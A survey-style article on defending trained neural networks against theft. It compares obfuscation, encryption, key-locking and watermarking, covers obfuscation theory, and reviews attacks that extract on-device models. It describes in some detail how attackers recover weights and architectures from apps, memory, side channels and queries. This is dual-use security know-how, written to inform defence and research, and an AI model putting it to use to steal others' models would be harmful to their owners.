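# Structural Obfuscation as a Defence for Neural Networks, Compared with Watermarking, Encryption and Other Protection Schemes

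## What can be stolen from a neural network, and what each protection scheme tries to do

Structural obfuscation is meant to protect a trained neural network from people who hold a copy of it. The owner changes the appearance or arrangement of the network's layers, neurons or connections without changing its outputs. Owners can also scramble or encrypt the numbers inside the network, lock it to a secret key or a particular chip, or mark it so that they can recognise a stolen copy.

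The need for protection has grown as companies have moved models onto devices they don't control. They used to keep models on their own servers and sell answers over the internet. Many now install the model itself on a phone, a sensor or a customer's machine. This gives faster answers and keeps the user's data on the device, but it also gives the device's owner a copy of the model. Copying the file takes very little effort compared with building the model. Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning*, list what goes into such a model: private data, a great deal of computing and long tuning by specialists.

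### Layers, neurons and weights

A typical network is a stack of layers, and each layer is a row of neurons. A neuron is a small piece of arithmetic. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results, adds one more number (the bias) and passes the sum through an activation function. A very common activation function is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero. For a whole layer, Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, write in effect

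h′ = σ(Wh + b)

where h is the list of numbers arriving from the layer below, W the table of weights, b the list of biases, σ the activation function and h′ the list that goes up to the next layer. Training sets the values in W and b. The architecture is the rest of the design: how many layers there are, of what type and width, and which feeds into which.

An attacker may want to steal a neural network's architecture, weights or behaviour. The architecture is the network's design, which is valuable when it took research to develop. The weights are the product of training that the owner paid for, and together with the architecture they make a complete working copy. The behaviour is the relation between inputs and outputs. An attacker can imitate it fairly well without seeing the weights, by collecting the model's answers and training a new network on them. This imitation, like any copy an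 attacker builds, is called a surrogate model.

These do not always matter equally. Many commercial models began as a public base model that the owner then trained further on private data (fine-tuning). The architecture of such a model is already public, and the owner's secret is how the private data changed the weights.

### Four attackers

The simplest attack is to extract the model from an app. *ModelObfuscator* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who downloads the app from a store, opens the package with an off-the-shelf tool such as Apktool, and looks for the model, which is usually a separate file with a recognisable extension such as .tflite. An unprotected file contains both the architecture and the weights, and being able to read both is called white-box access. Phone versions of a model generally can't compute gradients, which some further attacks need, but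 attackers can convert the model back into a format that can.

Encrypting the model file stops someone who unpacks the app, but not someone who owns the device and watches the app run, because the app has to decrypt the model before using it. According to OpenMLSys' *Security Protection of Models*, the decrypted model then stays in memory throughout. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on phone-based AI, describes ModelXtractor, a tool that finds the memory buffer holding the decrypted model and copies it out. Disguised models face the same kind of attack. *DynaMO* (2024) presents DLModelExplorer, which works out which piece of code each renamed layer calls at run time, attaches a data-collecting function where that code loads the weights, and so recovers the weights and the real computation graph. Huang and colleagues consider this attacker realistic as long as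 the attacker owns the phone, since watching a stranger's phone is much harder.

A side-channel attacker measures side effects of the computation, such as how long it takes, how much power it draws, and which memory addresses it accesses and when, without reading the model file or the contents of memory. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) reviews an attack that reconstructed a network's architecture, and then its weights, from memory traffic alone, even though the data in memory was encrypted. According to *Beyond TVLA* (2026), timing can reveal the activation function, and power or electromagnetic readings can reveal the types of layer. *Guess My Weight* (2026) recovers a single-precision weight from power measurements, so older descriptions of side channels as a threat mainly to the architecture now understate the risk. Giving a layer a meaningless name in the file offers no protection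 against this attacker, because the chip still performs the same multiplications.

The last attacker has black-box access, which means they can only send queries and see the answers. Those answers may reveal little. In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) checked 24 popular Android apps covering eight tasks and found that all of them showed users only a label, without the model's confidence scores. Learning from labels is slow and inaccurate, and takes tens of thousands of queries, while an attacker with the weights needs hardly any. But a model on sale has to return answers to customers, so hiding the model file can't stop this attacker.

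### Schemes for secrecy

ModelObfuscator, a structural obfuscation tool, makes five edits to a network. It replaces layer names with random strings, for example changing "Conv2D" to "Tozwyu". It encapsulates the parameters, partly because the shape of a weight table can show an expert what kind of layer it belongs to. It also obscures the network's structure, adds false shortcuts between layers, and adds extra layers. A custom software library shipped with the app still carries out the correct computation. Other versions of structural obfuscation reorder neurons or add dummy neurons that don't affect the output.

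Weight obfuscation transforms a network's weights so that the exposed copy is useless without a secret correction. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the general pattern in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*. The owner releases a scrambled table of weights to a fast but untrusted processor, usually a graphics chip. The processor multiplies the input by this table and returns a wrong result, which a small trusted component corrects. The scrambling might shuffle the table's columns, scale them by different factors, or add noise of a special form. The correction must take much less computation than the multiplication, or there would be no reason to hand the multiplication over.

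The trusted component normally runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor whose memory the device's owner and operating system are not supposed to be able to read. Intel's SGX and Arm's TrustZone are the usual examples. Putting the whole network inside would be the simplest solution, but Zhang and colleagues report that this can make it up to fifty times slower, and secure memory is small. Many designs therefore keep part of the network inside and leave the rest outside, with or without scrambling it.

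Encryption takes two forms. File encryption protects a model in storage and in transit, but only until the app loads it. Cryptographic computing also keeps the data encrypted during computation, either through homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, or through secure multi-party computation, which lets several machines compute jointly without revealing their private inputs to each other. Song and colleagues report that homomorphic encryption adds several orders of magnitude of overhead compared with running a model normally. They add that the cryptographic approaches leave the computational graph exposed, so even with this overhead they don't protect an owner whose secret is the architecture.

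### Schemes for control and for proof

Hiding how a model works does not control who can use it. The disguised model described in the first paragraph on this subject still gives correct answers to anyone who has the file and its library, so a thief can use it without understanding it. Song and colleagues criticise existing obfuscation because, once an owner has delivered a model, the recipient can call it and get valid outputs with or without the right to do so.

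Key-locked models work well only when a secret key or a particular chip is present. Song and colleagues' scheme, KeyObf, scales the weights and splits each correcting factor in two, leaving one half in the model and deriving the other from the user's key. MMGuard, described by Huang and colleagues, ties an Android model to one app by deriving the key from the app's signature information, so a copy moved into another app predicts badly. These schemes are vulnerable because the check often runs on the attacker's device, where the attacker can try to remove it.

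Watermarks and fingerprints serve a third goal, providing proof after a theft. A white-box watermark is an ownership message in the weights or internal activations. Lederer, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, explain the first such scheme, which Uchida and colleagues proposed in 2017. The owner picks a string of bits and a secret matrix, then adds a term to the training objective. This term pushes the weights towards values that produce the string when multiplied by the matrix and rounded to 0 or 1. To check a suspect model, the owner needs its weights, repeats the calculation and measures the share of wrong bits, called the bit error rate. A rate of about 50% is what random guessing would give, so the message is no longer readable.

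A black-box watermark is contained in the model's answers. The owner trains the model to give odd replies to a secret set of inputs, for instance to label certain abstract images "cat", and later tests a suspected copy by sending it those images, which requires no access to the weights. A fingerprint is a property that the model already has and that identifies it and its descendants, so the owner doesn't have to embed anything. *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (2026) notes the practical advantage that an owner can still fingerprint a model that was released without a watermark.

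Terminology varies between papers. Lederer and colleagues use "fingerprinting" only for embedded marks that show which customer leaked a copy, while *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to any method of verifying a model's identity or provenance. Content watermarks are statistical patterns in the text that a language model writes. They help to trace the text, but *SEAL* (2025) states that they do not protect the model itself.

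A watermark does not stop a thief from copying the marked model and running it as before. Lederer and colleagues call ownership verification a weak form of protection for this reason, and because the owner must first suspect a theft and then get some kind of access to the suspected copy. Obfuscation does not prove ownership, since nothing in a renamed or reordered network connects it to a person or a company, and a thief can disguise a stolen model as easily as its owner can. Attackers can also use obfuscation against a watermark. *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who rearrange a stolen network so that the owner's watermark reader looks for the message in the wrong places.

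### Why a network can wear a disguise

All of this depends on the fact that very different sets of weights can compute the same function. Two networks are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input, up to rounding.

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden ReLU neurons, A and B, and one output. The disguise swaps the neurons, multiplies A's incoming weights and bias by 5, and divides A's outgoing weight by 5.

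| Position in the file | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ | Bias | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, first neuron (A) | 2 | −1 | 1 | 5 |
| Original, second neuron (B) | 1 | 2 | −1 | −3 |
| Disguised, first neuron (B) | 1 | 2 | −1 | −3 |
| Disguised, second neuron (A, rescaled) | 10 | −5 | 5 | 1 |

In both versions, the output neuron adds a bias of 2 and applies no ReLU. Suppose x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1. In the original network, A computes 2·3 − 1·1 + 1 = 6 and B computes 1·3 + 2·1 − 1 = 4. Both are positive, so ReLU does not change them, and the output is 5·6 − 3·4 + 2 = 20. In the disguised network, B still gives 4, but A gives 10·3 − 5·1 + 5 = 30. The output is −3·4 + 1·30 + 2 = 20.

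The outputs match for other inputs too. With x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 3, A's sum is −2 in the original and −10 in the disguised version. ReLU turns both into zero, and both networks return −13. Yet all eight numbers in the table differ when the two files are compared position by position.

Swapping works with any activation function, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Rescaling works only if multiplying the activation function's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. This holds for ReLU, but not for older functions such as the sigmoid or for a ReLU with a ceiling. With a ceiling of 6, the rescaled neuron above would return 6 instead of 30, and the output would drop from 20 to −4. Song and colleagues, who use scaling to disguise networks, avoid this by shrinking the values, restoring them after the activation and applying the ceiling a second time.

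There are a huge number of ways to disguise a network's weights without changing its function, but only a few kinds. Deng and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks of the usual types, with the architecture fixed, swapping neurons and scaling them by positive factors are the only smooth transformations (in a precise technical sense) that preserve the function whatever the weights are. A layer of d neurons has d! orderings (d factorial, the product of all whole numbers up to d), which for 768 neurons is a number of nearly 1,900 digits, and each neuron can also be scaled by any positive factor. Particular networks may allow other transformations, and an owner willing to change the architecture can add parts, but an attacker still knows what kinds of change to expect.

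The attacker also may not need to reverse them, because the disguised network in the example returns 20, and that is all a user wants from it. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) shows that it is often possible to reconstruct a ReLU network up to swapping and scaling. Such an attack fails to recover only the original order and scale, which don't affect the output.

The example becomes weight obfuscation if the owner multiplies A's incoming numbers by 5, leaves its outgoing weight at 5, and keeps the division by 5 secret inside a TEE. The exposed file now returns 5·30 − 3·4 + 2 = 140, which is useless to an attacker who can't work out the missing factor.

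### What "effective" can mean

Designers of structural obfuscation usually claim that it makes more work for an attacker. *ModelObfuscator* does so, since the tools then available for reading model files fail on its output, and it adds negligible delay and about 20% more storage. This is useful to an app developer whose likeliest thief is an amateur, but the amount of extra work depends on which tools the attacker has. A year later DLModelExplorer read the weights out of the running app, and anyone with that program could skip most of the work the obfuscation had created.

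Schemes that hide weights can be measured against a firmer standard, the black-box baseline, which is how good a surrogate the attacker could build without the exposed weights. Zhang and colleagues define it as the case where the whole network sits inside a TEE that returns only labels. They treat this as the upper bound on the protection any scheme can offer if it leaves part of the network outside. Their reasoning seems sound, because customers must get answers and an attacker can train a surrogate on those answers. A scheme should not be blamed for what an attacker learns this way, or credited with protecting it, since the scheme controls only how much the exposed material adds.

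How well an obfuscation scheme appears to protect a model depends heavily on the attack used to test it. Zhou and colleagues tested six weight-obfuscation configurations on four models. An attacker who started from the scrambled weights as they stood reached an average accuracy of about 40%. Ignoring those weights and fine-tuning the public base model on 1% of the task data gave 62.5%, so an attacker would have no reason to use the scrambled weights unaltered. When the researchers exploited the structure of the scrambling, their surrogates averaged about 90%, against 91% for an attacker with the unprotected weights. The schemes therefore removed almost none of the advantage that an attacker gains from the weights over the public base model.

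The baseline depends on the attacker's data and starting point. On one language task, it was 46% for one of these models and 72% for another, with the same 1% of data. Where the public base model alone gives a thief most of the original's performance, any hiding scheme has less left to protect. The baseline is also an experimental figure, which a better query attack would raise. Because it measures how well a surrogate performs, it is of no use to an owner whose secret is the architecture. Control and proof need separate tests of how badly a locked model works without its key, and how often a watermark check misses a stolen copy or flags a model that wasn't stolen.

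A proved guarantee would be stronger than either of these, because it would cover attacks that nobody has yet invented. Zhou and colleagues describe the existing fast schemes for splitting a model between a TEE and a graphics chip as largely heuristic, and an incomplete proof can mislead. ArrowCloak, one of the schemes they broke, came with an argument relating the recovery of its weights to learning with errors, a problem cryptographers believe is hard. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) shows that the argument does not establish that recovery is hard, and then recovers the weights. The scheme adds the same hidden direction to every column of weights, and an attacker can estimate that direction and subtract it. Even a sound proof covers only the attackers it specifies. Zhang and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both exclude side-channel attacks on the TEE, so a guarantee under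 their assumptions would not cover an attacker who measures the TEE's power consumption.

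## What theory says about hiding a model that an attacker can run

Since about 2001, cryptographers have worked on a more abstract version of the owner's problem. They study how much information they can hide by rewriting a program when the attacker has a complete copy, can run it on any input and can read every instruction. A trained network is a program, so their results apply to it, though less directly than they may seem to.

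### Virtual black-box obfuscation

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, define the most ambitious goal, virtual black-box obfuscation. An obfuscator turns a program into another that computes the same function and is at most polynomially larger or slower. The definition is close to the black-box baseline, because it requires that anything an attacker can efficiently work out from the new program, someone could also work out just by sending inputs and reading answers.

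The formal version treats a program as a circuit C, built from AND, OR and NOT gates. For every efficient attacker A there must be an efficient simulator S, which never sees the code, such that for every circuit C

|Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C(1^|C|) = 1]| ≤ ε(|C|)

Here O(C) is the obfuscated circuit, |C| is the circuit's size (which S learns), the superscript C means that S may query the circuit, and ε is a quantity that shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial. The attacker outputs a single bit, such as a guess at whether the network has more than ten layers. Barak and colleagues chose such a modest requirement to prove that no obfuscator can meet even this one for all programs.

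Their proof relies on the fact that anyone who holds a program's code can feed that code to another program, which nobody can do with a black box. The proof uses two secret random strings, a and b, each k bits long. Program C outputs b when its input is a, and all zeros otherwise. Program D takes a program as its input, runs it on a, and outputs 1 if the result is b and 0 otherwise. An attacker who holds both programs can run D on C and get 1. Obfuscation can't prevent this, since the obfuscated C must still output b on input a.

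If C is replaced with a program that always outputs zeros, the attacker runs D on it and gets 0, except in the 1-in-2^k case where b is all zeros. The attacker can therefore tell the two cases apart. Someone who can only send queries has practically no chance of doing so, because they would have to guess a from 2^k possibilities or send D a program that happens to output b on input a. Barak and colleagues then combine C and D into one program, with an added input bit that selects between them.

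The proof needs another step for circuits, because a circuit has a fixed input length and the obfuscated C may be too long to fit into D. The modified D therefore helps the attacker run C one gate at a time on encrypted bits. This step requires one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse). An efficient obfuscator would imply that such functions exist, so the impossibility of efficient obfuscators holds without any unproved assumption. If one-way functions exist, the impossibility also holds for obfuscators that have unlimited computing time or make occasional errors on each input.

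### How far the impossibility reaches into neural networks

Barak and colleagues also show that, if factoring certain large numbers is hard, the counterexample fits into a threshold circuit of constant depth. A threshold gate adds up weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the total reaches a set level, so it is a neuron with a step activation function. Two ReLU neurons can reproduce this step: for a whole number s, ReLU(s + 1) − ReLU(s) is 1 when s is zero or more and 0 when s is negative. One could therefore write the counterexample as a ReLU network with a fixed number of layers, so no method can perfectly hide every neural network, or even every shallow one.

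The theorem leaves open whether a particular photo classifier can be hidden. The counterexample has a planted secret and a built-in test for it, and nobody trains networks like that. Barak and colleagues call it "somewhat contrived". The theorem also applies only to attackers who hold the whole program, so it doesn't cover a design that keeps part of the computation inside a TEE.

Some functions are easy to obfuscate perfectly. If an attacker can learn a function exactly by querying it, the owner can run the same learning procedure and publish the result, which reveals nothing that queries would not. This meets the strictest definition of obfuscation but gives the function no protection, which matters a lot for ReLU networks.

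### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), that their proof does not rule out. iO requires that if two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart. It is the ideal form of structural obfuscation in the sense that it would hide which of two such circuits the owner started from. In the two-neuron example in the previous section, an attacker could not find out whether the owner started from the original file or the reordered and rescaled one. iO would also hide which of two architectures the owner used, provided that both compute exactly the same function and the owner pads them to equal size.

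However, the guarantee does not specify anything that stays secret. Barak and colleagues point out that a very slow iO trivially exists, which lists all circuits of the given size in alphabetical order and outputs the first that computes the right function. This satisfies the definition even if that circuit displays the owner's weights plainly. They also prove that an efficient iO, applied to a suitably padded circuit, makes any two circuits about as hard to tell apart as any other obfuscator could. So if some method can hide a given feature of a network, iO can too, but one still has to show that such a method exists.

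Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, proved that iO exists for all circuits of polynomial size if four assumptions hold. The first two are that learning with errors (LWE) and learning parity with noise (LPN) are hard. LWE, which ArrowCloak's security argument also invoked, is the problem of solving linear equations whose right-hand sides all contain small errors. In LPN, the errors are rare but can be of any size. The third assumption, SXDH, is that recognising related powers of an element is hard in certain groups, even though computing powers is easy. The fourth is that a very simple kind of pseudorandom generator exists, which stretches a short random string into a longer one while each output bit depends on only a few input bits. All four assumptions have long histories outside iO. Earlier constructions had relied on assumptions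 invented for the purpose, and cryptanalysts had broken several of them.

The theorem needs the problems to be subexponentially hard, meaning that they resist attackers who run for 2^(λ^c) steps, where c is some positive constant and λ is the security parameter, which sets the scheme's strength. Since the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, which gave a faster algorithm for the logic problem 3-SAT, researchers have derived faster attacks on related problems. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote under Smart's prompting, derives an attack on structured forms of LWE but states that it is not practical. *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* (kjfriedo), a Slovak news item, reports an algorithm by Akshima, Kiltz and colleagues for the discrete logarithm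 on elliptic curves, the usual setting for SXDH. The algorithm takes 2^O(b/(log b)^(1/4)) steps for a b-bit field.

Neither attack contradicts the theorem's assumptions. An exponent such as b/(log b)^(1/4) still grows faster than b^c for every c below 1, and Jain and colleagues need only some c above zero. Stronger assumptions are more vulnerable. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (2026) distinguishes hardness against 2^O(n^β) steps, for a constant β below 1, from hardness against 2^o(n) steps, where the exponent can be any function that grows more slowly than n. An attack at the new speeds would break the 2^o(n) assumption.

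Running time is the bigger obstacle. In *Obfuscation*, Vitalik (2026), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, estimates that these constructions have a running time above λ^10, or 10^20 at λ = 100. The usual value of λ is 100 or 120. A network must also first be converted into a circuit that carries out every multiplication with gates. A newer design, diamond iO, is much faster but relies on far less tested assumptions, and Vitalik (2026) still considers it infeasible in *Obfuscation (Part II)*.

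### When hiding a model erases its watermark

Owners might hope to combine the two defences, marking a model and then obfuscating it so that nobody can find the mark. Barak and colleagues prove that for one class of marks the defences conflict, and that a thief could use iO as a watermark remover. Their argument needs these premises:

- The marked program computes exactly the same function as the original.
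- An unmarked program almost never appears to carry a mark when the owner checks it with a random secret key.
- The mark has some resistance to removal. This can be very slight: against every efficient attacker there need only be some program and message for which removal fails a non-negligible share of the time.
- The size of the marked program depends only on the size of the original.
- An efficient iO exists.

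Suppose all of them hold. Take an unmarked program and pad it with useless gates until it is as large as its marked version, which the size premise allows. The two now have the same size and compute the same function, so once a thief has run both through the iO, no efficient test can tell the results apart. The owner's mark reader is an efficient test, and it almost never finds a mark in the obfuscated unmarked program, so it must almost never find one in the obfuscated marked program either. But running the iO is an efficient attack, which needs neither the key nor any idea of where the mark is, and the resistance premise requires it to fail noticeably often for some program and message. The premises therefore contradict each other, so if iO exists, no mark that leaves the function exactly unchanged can have even this slight resistance.

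A crude version of this attack needs no cryptography. If an owner records a message in the order of a layer's neurons, a thief can erase it by sorting the neurons by the size of their first weight, which doesn't change the network's answers. Sorting replaces every equivalent ordering with a single standard one, as the alphabetical iO does with whole circuits.

Most real watermarks fall outside the proof because they change the model's function. The change is obvious in a black-box watermark, where the owner trains the model to give strange answers to secret inputs. It is less visible in the white-box scheme of Uchida and colleagues, which alters the training and so produces a slightly different function than ordinary training would. Barak and colleagues note that their proof fails once marking may change the function a little, and that obfuscation might then help the owner, who could change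 the answer at one random input and use the obfuscator to hide the change.

Changing the model's function slightly protects white-box marks less well than black-box ones. Obfuscation must preserve the model's answers, including the strange ones, so a mark in the answers survives, but it need not preserve a table of weights in which the owner can look for a message. This proof therefore doesn't rule out a white-box mark that changes the function slightly, though obfuscation may still make the mark unreadable.

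### What queries reveal anyway

Even perfect hiding can't protect what a model's outputs reveal, and for some ReLU networks the outputs reveal everything. As the input moves along a straight line, a ReLU network's output changes linearly except at critical points, where a neuron switches on or off and the slope changes. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes how attackers use these critical points to recover the weights.

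The two-neuron network from the previous section illustrates the method. Neuron A computes 2x₁ − x₂ + 1, neuron B computes x₁ + 2x₂ − 1, and the output is 5·ReLU(A) − 3·ReLU(B) + 2. An attacker who does not know these formulas holds x₂ at 0, varies x₁, and measures how steeply the output changes in each direction.

| Range of x₁ | Slope in the x₁ direction | Slope in the x₂ direction |
|---|---|---|
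| below −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 to 1 | 10 | −5 |
| above 1 | 7 | −11 |

At −0.5 the slopes change by 10 and −5, so A's weights are in the ratio 2 to −1. At 1 the slopes change by −3 and −6, so B's weights are in the ratio 1 to 2. The positions of the bends then give the biases.

A neuron that switches off at −0.5 could produce the same bend as one that switches on there, so the attacker still has to test which combination of active and inactive neurons fits the measured slopes. If A were active on the left, it would contribute slopes of −10 and 5 there, and if B were active, it would contribute 3 and 6. Only the combination with both inactive gives the measured slopes of 0 and 0. Two neurons allow four combinations and n neurons allow 2^n, which is why finding the signs took so much effort in early attacks. Once the attacker knows a layer, they can calculate the inputs to the next one and repeat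 the process.

Structural obfuscation doesn't hinder this attack, since the disguised version of the network would produce the same table.

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) used this approach on a digit-recognition network with 100,000 parameters. The attack needed about 3 million queries, and the copy's output differed from the original's by at most 2^−25 on any input. Canales-Martínez and colleagues later replaced the exponential search over signs with a polynomial-time method, and applied it to an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons each and about 1.2 million parameters.

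These attacks need precise numerical outputs because the attacker has to locate each bend and measure small differences in slope. According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), the polynomial-time attacks typically rely on 64-bit arithmetic and on fairly small or simple networks whose layers do not widen. They do not work on the study's larger convolutional networks, which use 16-bit arithmetic. An attacker who owns the device may be able to overcome some of these limits. The same paper describes how Coqueret and colleagues extended extraction beyond fully connected networks by using electromagnetic emissions to tell whether individual ReLUs were on.

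Returning only labels makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out. The attacker can still find where the label flips, and that boundary also bends where neurons switch. Carlini and colleagues published a polynomial-time attack for this setting, but Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, argue that its assumptions become unrealistic in deeper networks, where meeting them can take exponentially many queries. *Normal Alignment* (2026) improves the recovery of signs from labels, but its experiments used images shrunk to 64 or 192 input numbers, far fewer than a phone photograph has.

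Defences designed for this attack have had mixed results. The attacker collects many bends and has to sort them by neuron. The TraintoDefend scheme makes this sorting harder by training neurons to have similar weights, but the November 2026 attack breaks the scheme by sorting the bends with an adaptive clustering method.

For now, exact extraction is a serious threat to small, high-precision ReLU networks but a remote one to most commercial models, whose owners have more to fear from approximate surrogates. Putting a model on a device helps attackers with both kinds of attack. The device's owner can query the model as often as the processor allows, without fees or monitoring, and can often read the raw outputs that the app reduces to a label.

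Perfect hiding is impossible in general, and iO takes too much computation to be practical. Theory offers an app developer little between the two. Barak and colleagues leave open whether useful restricted families of programs can be obfuscated, and whether an obfuscator could succeed if it only had to preserve answers on typical inputs. Their theorems also provide no way to calculate how many days a renamed and rearranged network will delay a competent attacker, or how much accuracy a surrogate loses when the weights are scrambled. So far, people have learned those quantities only by experiment.

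## Experiments on hiding a model's architecture

Experiments on hiding architectures have mostly followed a cycle. Researchers disguise a network and show that existing tools can't identify its architecture, then someone writes a tool that can, and researchers develop a new disguise. A disguise that defeats existing tools may not work against an attacker who has read the paper describing it, so it matters a great deal whether the attacker in each test knew about the defence.

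### Disguising the model file in an app

Zhou and colleagues designed ModelObfuscator for TensorFlow Lite (TFLite), the most widely used software for running networks on phones. An ordinary TFLite app contains a model file, which lists the layers and stores their weights, and a library, which holds the code for each type of layer. ModelObfuscator changes the two together in five steps. When it renames a layer, it stores a copy of the layer's code under the new name so that the library can still find it. Before renaming, the 510 layers in the test models shared 50 names. The tool also moves the weights from the model file into each layer's compiled code, and replaces the output shape recorded for each layer with either a random shape or the largest one in the model. The other two steps add shortcuts and extra layers. The modified library ignores the false shapes and the shortcuts, and the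 outputs of the extra layers don't affect the model's answer.

The researchers tested the tool on ten models, two from Android apps (one recognises fruit, the other diagnoses skin cancer) and eight from TensorFlow Hub, a public collection. The disguised models gave exactly the same outputs as the originals on 1,000 random inputs and took about 1% longer to run. With 20 shortcuts and 20 extra layers, they needed an average of 74.8 MB of working memory, up from 62.2 MB. The paper's introduction attributes this 20% overhead to storage. The apps also took up 3.2 to 59.8 MB more storage space, mainly because every renamed layer needs its own copy of the code.

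Without obfuscation, one conversion tool could read all ten models, two others could read nine each, and a program that parses the model in the memory buffer could read all ten. Any one of the five steps stopped all four tools, apparently because they couldn't process a file that departed from the standard format, since even an unused shortcut was enough. Another attack, Smart App Attack, searches the internet for a public model with similar features. It found a match for eight of the ten models, and hiding the weights reduced this to two. The other steps made no difference on their own, but all five together stopped the attack.

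None of these attacks was designed for ModelObfuscator. Zhou and colleagues accept that someone could reverse-engineer the compiled library, but they expect this to take a lot of manual work and suggest also obfuscating the library's code.

### Watching the disguised model run

DLModelExplorer, the attack from *DynaMO* that reads the weights out of the running app, needs very little manual work. Several of its designers had worked on ModelObfuscator and knew it well. The library has to look up each layer's code by the layer's name, so the attacker can use even a random name such as "wripyx" to find the right function. Because TFLite is open source, the attacker also knows which routine inside that function loads the weights.

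To find the extra layers, DLModelExplorer replaces one layer's arithmetic with an instruction to copy its input to its output, then runs the model again. If the model's output stays the same, the layer was doing nothing and the attacker can discard it. The tool then works out what each remaining layer does. For layers with weights, the shapes of the input, weights and output are usually enough to identify the operation. For the others, the tool tries candidate operators on the recorded input until one produces the recorded output.

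On the same ten models, the tool extracted 98.76% of the weights, distinguished genuine layers from added ones with 99.89% accuracy, and identified the type of 98.39% of layers. The paper's results table supports these figures, though its introduction gives slightly different ones. The tool runs the model at most twice per layer, and the attack took 5 to 20 minutes per model. The suggestion that owners also obfuscate the library's code has not been tested against this attack.

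The researchers didn't test DLModelExplorer on false structure information or unused shortcuts, because simpler methods remove both. The false shapes exist only in the file. While the model runs, the data passing between layers has its true shape, which an attacker can read with an official TFLite function. An attacker can find the unused shortcuts by deleting them one at a time and checking whether the model still works. Extra layers are slightly harder to detect because they take part in the computation, but the copying test exposes them too, and any other addition that the computation doesn't need is similarly vulnerable.

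DynaMO, the defence in the same paper, therefore makes the added layers necessary to the model's output. For example, the owner might multiply a layer's weights and bias by 0.5 and have an extra layer further on multiply by 2. Replacing the extra layer with a copying instruction would then change the output, so the layer appears genuine to an attacker who tries it. Earlier schemes undid the scaling in a separate step at the start of the next layer, where an attacker could spot it and read off the factor. DynaMO instead puts the correction into the weights of a layer it picks at random from those that can carry it.

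| What DLModelExplorer achieved | Earlier obfuscation | DynaMO |
|---|---|---|
| Weights extracted | 98.76% | 52.52% |
| Layer types identified | 98.39% | 57.60% |
| Genuine and added layers told apart | 99.89% | 60.04% |
| Similarity of recovered structure to the original (0 to 1) | 0.98 | 0.58 |

DynaMO achieved this with up to 30 extra layers and very little overhead. On a Xiaomi phone, processing 1,000 inputs took an average of 74.8 seconds, compared with 73.9 for the original models.

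However, the scores probably overstate how much the attacker lost. DLModelExplorer identified only 0.5% of the added layers and labelled almost everything genuine, so its score of 60.04% is close to the share of layers that were genuine. For three of the ten models, the score for layer types equals the score for telling genuine layers from added ones. This would happen if the attack had identified every genuine layer correctly and lost points only on the added ones.

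The figure for weights has a similar problem, because it counts weights as extracted only if they match the original values. Scaled weights fail this test, even though together with their corrections they compute the same function as the original model. An attacker who copied everything, including the added layers, might still have a working model. *DynaMO* doesn't report whether the recovered networks worked, so its evidence is about whether the original design and weights stay secret, and has little bearing on whether someone can steal a usable copy.

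The paper also doesn't test an attacker who knows about DynaMO. An extra layer begins as an identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, and the correction only changes the ones to some other number. Trained layers practically never look like this, so such an attacker could find the extra layers, merge each into a neighbour and recover a network much closer to the original.

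### Adding a key to the disguise

KeyObf, a scheme from November 2026, combines ModelObfuscator's renaming and false structure with DynaMO's scaling, and keeps part of each correction out of the model. Song and colleagues tested it on six image classifiers using CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. With the right key, the models averaged 71.38% accuracy, compared with 71.39% for the originals. Average inference time rose from 208.65 to 391.31 milliseconds. Almost all of this increase came from the obfuscation, since a version without the key took 390.01 milliseconds.

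DLModelExplorer extracted 48.9% of KeyObf's weights, compared with 51.6% for DynaMO in the same tests. It extracted the same percentage from KeyObf with and without the key, so the key didn't improve secrecy by this measure. The key did help to control use. When the researchers bypassed the authentication check, the version without the key worked normally, but the full version couldn't complete its corrections.

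Song and colleagues assume that a thief has no valid key, and that paying customers may inspect the model but won't share their keys. Every customer receives the same model and the same missing factors, with the factors encrypted under a different key for each customer. The library decrypts the factors on the customer's device whenever the model runs, so a dishonest customer could copy them from the device's memory and unlock the model for everybody. The experiments don't include this attacker.

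### Giving each device a different model

An attacker may want to fool a model rather than steal it. An adversarial example is an input with small changes, often invisible to people, that make a network give the wrong answer. If all copies of an app contain the same model, an attacker can find such an input on their own phone and use it against everyone else's. Ordinary structural obfuscation can't prevent this, because functionally equivalent models make the same mistakes however different their files look.

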